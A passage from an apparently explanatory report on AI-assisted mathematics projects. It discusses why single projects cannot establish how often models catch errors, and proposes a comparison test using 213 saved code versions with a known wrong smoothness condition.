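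A single project can disprove a general claim. In Weinhold's project, two models from different developers missed a basic error through more than forty exchanges. In Ilin's, a theorem passed Lean and repeated hostile reviews but still contained the wrong definition.

A single project cannot show how typical its results are, or whether a simpler arrangement would have worked as well. People are also more likely to write about projects that worked. Even a complete list of the errors each model caught can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the errors nobody has found yet.

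Some of these projects kept records that would allow a comparison later. Ilin published all 213 saved versions of the code. Someone could give the version with the wrong smoothness condition to many fresh sessions of several models, with ordinary and hostile instructions, and count how often each model detects the mistake. Repeating the test on the corrected version would measure false alarms. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of this mistake, so the test would also need errors that nobody has publicised.

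None of the five projects used the formaliser, critic, adversary and translator together, and no published study appears to test all four together. The hostile auditors worked from the original notation, and the plain-language versions went to people, not to an adversary. No account describes a model rebuilding finished work from its specification in a second programming or proof language. The AI co-mathematician's score comes closest to a test of a complete arrangement, but that system used different roles, and it had a larger computing budget than the single model it was compared with.
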